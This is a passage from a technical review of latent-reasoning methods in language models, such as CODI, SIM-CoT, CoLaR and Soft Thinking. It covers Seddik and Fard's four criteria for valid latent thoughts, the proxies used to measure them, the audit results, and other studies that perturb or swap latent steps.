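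But two wordings seldom induce exactly the same distribution in a real language model. The remark about *Hamlet* would probably shift the answer probabilities slightly, even if the most likely answer stayed the same. A valid thought would then have to distinguish the question with the remark from the question without it. If no two questions induce exactly the same distribution, a thought that copies the whole question counts as minimal. Lowering the threshold I₀ would allow real compression, but the theorem would no longer apply. This is the most serious limit on the theorem, since compression is one of the main reasons for using latent thoughts.

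### What other lists include

Wang and Jordan have no separate stability criterion. They expect non-spurious features to remain informative on new datasets, which would make stability a consequence of causality. Their efficiency criterion resembles minimality, and their disentanglement criterion is much stricter than Seddik and Fard's separability. Achille and Soatto have no criterion for whether a network uses a representation, and they don't treat their criteria as independent. They argue that enforcing sufficiency and minimality is enough, because invariance and disentanglement then follow in deep networks with noisy layers.

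Seddik and Fard's list omits completeness. Zhang and Wang include it among their five criteria for dictionaries of features, meaning that every concept has a feature, but they leave out stability across training runs. They describe the five as necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on how later layers use the features.

Researchers who study circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task inside a model, use completeness in another sense. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, requires a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. A faithful circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on the task. Let F measure performance on the task, C be the circuit and M the whole model. The circuit is complete if, for every set K of its components,

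|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. The purpose is to catch backups. If a network can use either of two copies of the shape, (s, s), a circuit with only one copy is faithful. But if we remove that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model carries on with the other copy, so the circuit is incomplete. None of Seddik and Fard's four criteria would object to the second copy, because it adds no information and merges no thoughts.

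Minimality has a different meaning for circuits too: each component must make a large difference once some set of other components has been removed. Both copies of the shape pass, since each becomes essential when the other is gone. According to *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a complete circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, while minimality is independent of both properties. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) states that faithfulness, completeness and minimality are in tension and can't always be satisfied together.

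Human understanding is the other notable omission. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) starts from it instead, and its first premise is that the model's concepts should be aligned with the user's. Since the aligned concepts are the main parts of the model that the user understands, holding them constant should keep the output constant. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background shouldn't change the answer.

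In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) define interpretability as successful communication with a particular person. A doctor may need an explanation that uses the concept "intraepithelial", but the same explanation would mean nothing to a patient. They argue that alignment with a person's concepts is strictly stronger than disentanglement. For example, a coordinate that depends only on an object's hue but numbers the hues in random order would be disentangled, yet few people would recognise it as colour. Valid thoughts can be even harder to understand, since any one-to-one relabelling is allowed. Seddik and Fard accept that the best thoughts for a model may be opaque to people.

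## One audit that measures all four criteria

Seddik and Fard also tested whether existing latent-reasoning methods produce valid thoughts. Their definitions involve exact probabilities, mutual information and meaning, which no one can compute for a real model, so they replaced each criterion with a measurable proxy. Several of their verdicts depend on which proxies they chose.

### Six methods

Three of the methods need no training. Soft Thinking feeds the model an average of all its token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), weighted by each token's probability of coming next. Stochastic Soft Thinking adds random noise before computing the weights. Latent Thinking applies Coconut's mechanism to an ordinary model, using its last hidden state as the next input. Seddik and Fard ran each method for 1 to 128 latent steps on five open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion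 parameters. They tested them on the 4,520 problems of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which cover 23 kinds of reasoning. The models got 8% to 20% of the problems right on a single attempt.

The other three methods train a small model to reason in vectors. CODI trains it to reach the same hidden state that a teacher model reaches after written reasoning. SIM-CoT also requires that a decoder can recover each written step from the corresponding vector. CoLaR trains each vector to match an average over several consecutive tokens of the written reasoning. Seddik and Fard tested published versions of all three on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The CODI and SIM-CoT versions were built on Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-2, and the CoLaR version only on Llama 3.2 1B.

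### From definitions to scores

For causality, they split an output into the reasoning u and a final segment v, which is the last 32 tokens or, for the trained methods, the answer. They compute the model's next-token probabilities over v with the written reasoning in the context, and again with the thought T in its place. KL(T) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The share of the reasoning recovered is

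R(T) = 1 − KL(T) / KL(no thought)

The written reasoning itself scores 1, and leaving it out scores 0. A thought has a negative score if it makes the predictions worse than no thought.

Minimality uses cross-entropy (CE), which measures how badly the model predicts a text. One prompt supplies the thought and asks for the answer. Another supplies the thought and the output Y and asks the model to restate the question X. This gives two ratios:

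r_Y = [CE(Y | nothing) − CE(Y | T)] / [CE(Y | nothing) − CE(Y | Y)]

r_X = [CE(X | Y) − CE(X | Y, T)] / [CE(X | Y) − CE(X | Y, X)]

r_Y is the information about the output, and r_X is the extra information about the question. The output text has the ideal score, (r_Y, r_X) = (1, 0), and an absent thought scores (0, 0). A thought passes if it is closer to the output text than to either an absent thought or the question text. If r_X is near zero, r_Y must exceed one half for the thought to pass.

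For separability, the model writes eight outputs for each question, and a separate embedding model turns them into vectors with an average ē. A linear map φ learns to predict ē from the thought. Two held-out questions from the same task count as separated if

cos(φ(T₁), ē₁) − cos(φ(T₁), ē₂) > δ

The projected thought must be closer to its own question's outputs than to the other question's. The score is the share of pairs separated with δ = 0, so random guessing would score 50%.

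The stability score also uses the eight outputs. Seddik and Fard group outputs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, then test whether the thought reveals that a question has more than one group. They subtract the average thought of questions with one group from the average thought of questions with several, and project every held-out thought onto the resulting direction. The score is the probability that a question with several groups has a higher projection than a question with one. The definition is stricter, since it requires the thought to reveal the odds of each answer. The grouping may also count differences in wording as differences in meaning, since a long and a short "yes" can have quite different embeddings.

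### Why the controls matter

The highest R of any training-free method was 34.2%, for Latent Thinking with 16 steps on Llama 3.3 70B. A thought from a different question in the same task scored 34.1%, and random vectors scored 31.0%, so almost none of the effect depends on what the thought contains. The 34.2% is therefore not evidence that the thought replaces a third of the written reasoning. A thought passes only if its R is closer to 1 than to the random vectors' R.

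The thought must do better than an embedding of the question on separability and stability, because a thought that only copied the question would distinguish most pairs of questions without containing any reasoning.

By these standards, every training-free method fails all four criteria when scores are averaged over the five models. Causality is the clearest failure, because no method passes it on any single model. With 128 steps of Latent Thinking on Llama 3.1 8B, R falls to −358%, meaning the error is more than four times as large as with no thought.

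The other failures are less uniform. On Llama 3.3 70B, one step of Latent Thinking separates 86.7% of pairs, compared with 86.6% for the question embedding. One step of Soft Thinking beats the question embedding on stability by about 2 points on both 32-billion-parameter models. On Llama 3.1 8B, 128 steps of Soft Thinking reach an r_Y of 54%.

The question embedding also scores surprisingly high as a reference for stability, at 92% to 94% on three of the models. This is probably because the benchmark mixes 23 tasks, some of which produce disagreement far more often than others, so recognising the task would be enough for a high score. On GSM8K, which has only one kind of task, the question embedding scores 56% to 66%.

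### The trained methods

| Measure (%) | CODI, Llama | SIM-CoT, Llama | CoLaR, Llama | CODI, GPT-2 | SIM-CoT, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning recovered, R | 89.0 | 92.2 | 2.1 | 83.8 | 76.5 |
| R, thought from another question | 39.9 | 45.8 | −104 | 55.5 | 38.6 |
| R, random vectors | 64.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Output information, r_Y | 4.3 | 10.4 | 28.3 | 33.4 | 25.3 |
| Separability | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 97.7 | 99.5 |
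| Separability, question embedding | 91.3 | 91.6 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| Stability | 79.0 | 80.8 | 62.6 | 78.5 | 80.6 |
| Stability, question embedding | 56.4 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 61.6 |
| Accuracy | 55.5 | 55.7 | 25.5 | 42.5 | 39.3 |

CODI and SIM-CoT pass everything except minimality, and CoLaR passes only separability and stability.

On Llama, random vectors recover 64% of the reasoning for CODI and 74% for SIM-CoT. Training always included latent steps, so removing them probably disrupts these models more than filling the positions with noise. The real thoughts still close about 70% of the gap that the random vectors leave, and on Llama a thought from another question does worse than noise. The models' output therefore depends on the content of the thoughts.

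The minimality results are much harder to interpret. CODI's thoughts on Llama recover 89% of the reasoning when they occupy their usual place, but only 4.3% of the output information (r_Y) when the model is asked about them in a prompt. The two measures cover slightly different text, since r_Y is computed over the whole output, but the gap more likely arises because the model can't read its thoughts outside the position where it learned to use them. Soft Thinking reaches an r_Y of 47.6% on GSM8K with the untrained version of the same model. Its vectors are mixtures of ordinary token embeddings, which should be easier to read in any prompt.

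Seddik and Fard recognise that a low r_X doesn't show that a thought has discarded surplus information when r_Y is low too. For CODI and SIM-CoT, r_X may not have been measurable. Seddik and Fard set it to zero whenever even the text of the question barely helps the model restate the question, which would explain why r_X is exactly 0.0 for both methods and for the random vectors they were compared with. The derivation also assumes that the prediction errors of the two prompts differ by the same amount for every kind of thought, which is implausible if the model can read some kinds and not others. The universal failure on minimality is therefore weak evidence that the thoughts contain surplus information.

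Whether a separability score is good depends on the reference, which is the score of the question embedding. The question embedding separates 91% to 95% of pairs for the trained methods and 99.98% for the training-free methods on GSM8K. The second figure is probably higher because the training-free models write longer outputs that repeat more of the question. One step of Latent Thinking separates 99.99% of pairs on GSM8K, which is more than any trained method but almost no better than the question embedding.

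CoLaR also passes the stability criterion only narrowly. It beats the question embedding by 2.3 points, compared with 16 to 23 points for CODI and SIM-CoT, and scores below an embedding of the outputs (68.9%).

Seddik and Fard did not test any of the methods for the other half of stability, lexical invariance. Each method produces a single thought per question, so they could not compare thoughts for differently worded answers. The half they did measure is the redundant one in their theorem.

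### Accuracy and design choices

Each trained method more often gave wrong answers to questions with low scores on a measure. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of reasoning recovered, and it was lowest for the least separable and least stable questions. Difficult questions could lower both the scores and the accuracy, so this doesn't show that better thoughts would produce better answers. The link between scores and accuracy is weaker across methods. CoLaR separates slightly more pairs than CODI on Llama but answers fewer than half as many questions correctly. The separability score concerns the outputs a model writes, whether right or wrong.

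Seddik and Fard conclude that every design choice they examined worsens at least one criterion. Taking more steps is the clearest example. On Llama 3.1 8B, going from 1 to 32 steps of Soft Thinking raises separability from 57% to 79% and r_Y from 7% to 44%, but more steps generally reduce its stability and causality. The gain in separability comes from averaging over the steps, since a single step hardly does better than a random vector. For Latent Thinking, more steps reduce causality, separability and stability. Adding noise to Soft Thinking has little effect.

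They also report that supervising every latent step, as SIM-CoT does, lowers the gain in causality, but this result depends on the control. Relative to random vectors, the average gain over the two base models is 46 points for CODI and 42 for SIM-CoT. Relative to thoughts from other questions, SIM-CoT has the larger average gain, at 42 points compared with 39 for CODI.

### Audits that disturb the latent steps

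Most other audits test whether a model needs its latent steps, not whether the steps can replace a text. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) added noise roughly 100 times as large as the latent vectors. On GSM8K with Llama, accuracy fell from 56% to 27% for CODI, from 56% to 10% for SIM-CoT and from 25% to 3% for CoLaR. When they removed the latent steps, CoLaR's accuracy dropped almost to zero, and they judged it the method most dependent on those steps.

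CoLaR is also the only trained method that fails causality in Seddik and Fard's audit. The two results are compatible, because a model can rely on a thought that is a poor substitute for written reasoning. A control supports this reading. CoLaR's error is twice as high with a thought from another question as with no thought, so the model responds to what the thought contains.

The choice of task matters at least as much. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about chains of invented categories, Cui and colleagues' noise left CODI's accuracy unchanged at 80.8% with GPT-2 and lowered it by less than half a point with Llama. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that Coconut and CODI almost always give the same answers to such puzzles without any latent steps. They also trained models that could answer either directly or after latent steps. The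 two modes differed by at most 0.4 points on two logic datasets, so the apparent advantage of latent reasoning there seems to come from the training. Seddik and Fard tested the trained methods only on GSM8K, where latent steps matter more. CODI met the causality criterion there, but it may not do so on logic puzzles.

On GSM8K, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode a correct chain of steps from the thoughts in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, compared with 2% to 8% for chains taken from other problems. They caution that this doesn't prove the model uses those steps. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) support this caution in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, where they found similar decodable patterns in a control model with learned placeholder tokens instead of latent thoughts.

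Aswal and colleagues also object to sorting thoughts into used and unused. Removing Coconut's thoughts lowered its accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%, but on ProsQA only from 98.0% to 97.8%. Yet even on ProsQA, amplifying the directions to which the model's loss is most sensitive changed more answers than amplifying random directions. This shows that the thoughts can influence the answer, but because the amplification was as high as 100 times, it doesn't show that they ordinarily do.

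The result can depend on what replaces the latent states. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, replaced all of CODI's latent states on ProsQA, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model. An average state changed 0.4% of the answers, noise of the usual size changed 1.4%, and zeros changed 36.9%. Someone who tried only zeros would conclude that the thoughts matter a great deal. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found that zeroing a single step often changed 10% to 20% of GSM8K answers, but part of that effect may come from zeros being an unfamiliar input. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, in tests of four models that reason about images, at least one uninformative replacement always left accuracy roughly the same.

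Jin and colleagues also edited ProsQA puzzles so that the correct answer changed. As Coconut's training moved more of the reasoning into latent steps, its accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of correctly solved puzzles on which it followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Accuracy and reasoning diverged much more here than the correlations in Seddik and Fard's audit would suggest.

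A more direct test of content is to insert the thought from one question into another and check whether the answer changes to match. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) applies this test to pairs of "twin" questions that the model answers correctly. The answer switched to the twin's in 91% of cases after the first stage of training and in 76% after the second. When Jin and colleagues exchanged Coconut's thoughts between original and edited ProsQA puzzles, the answers rarely changed.
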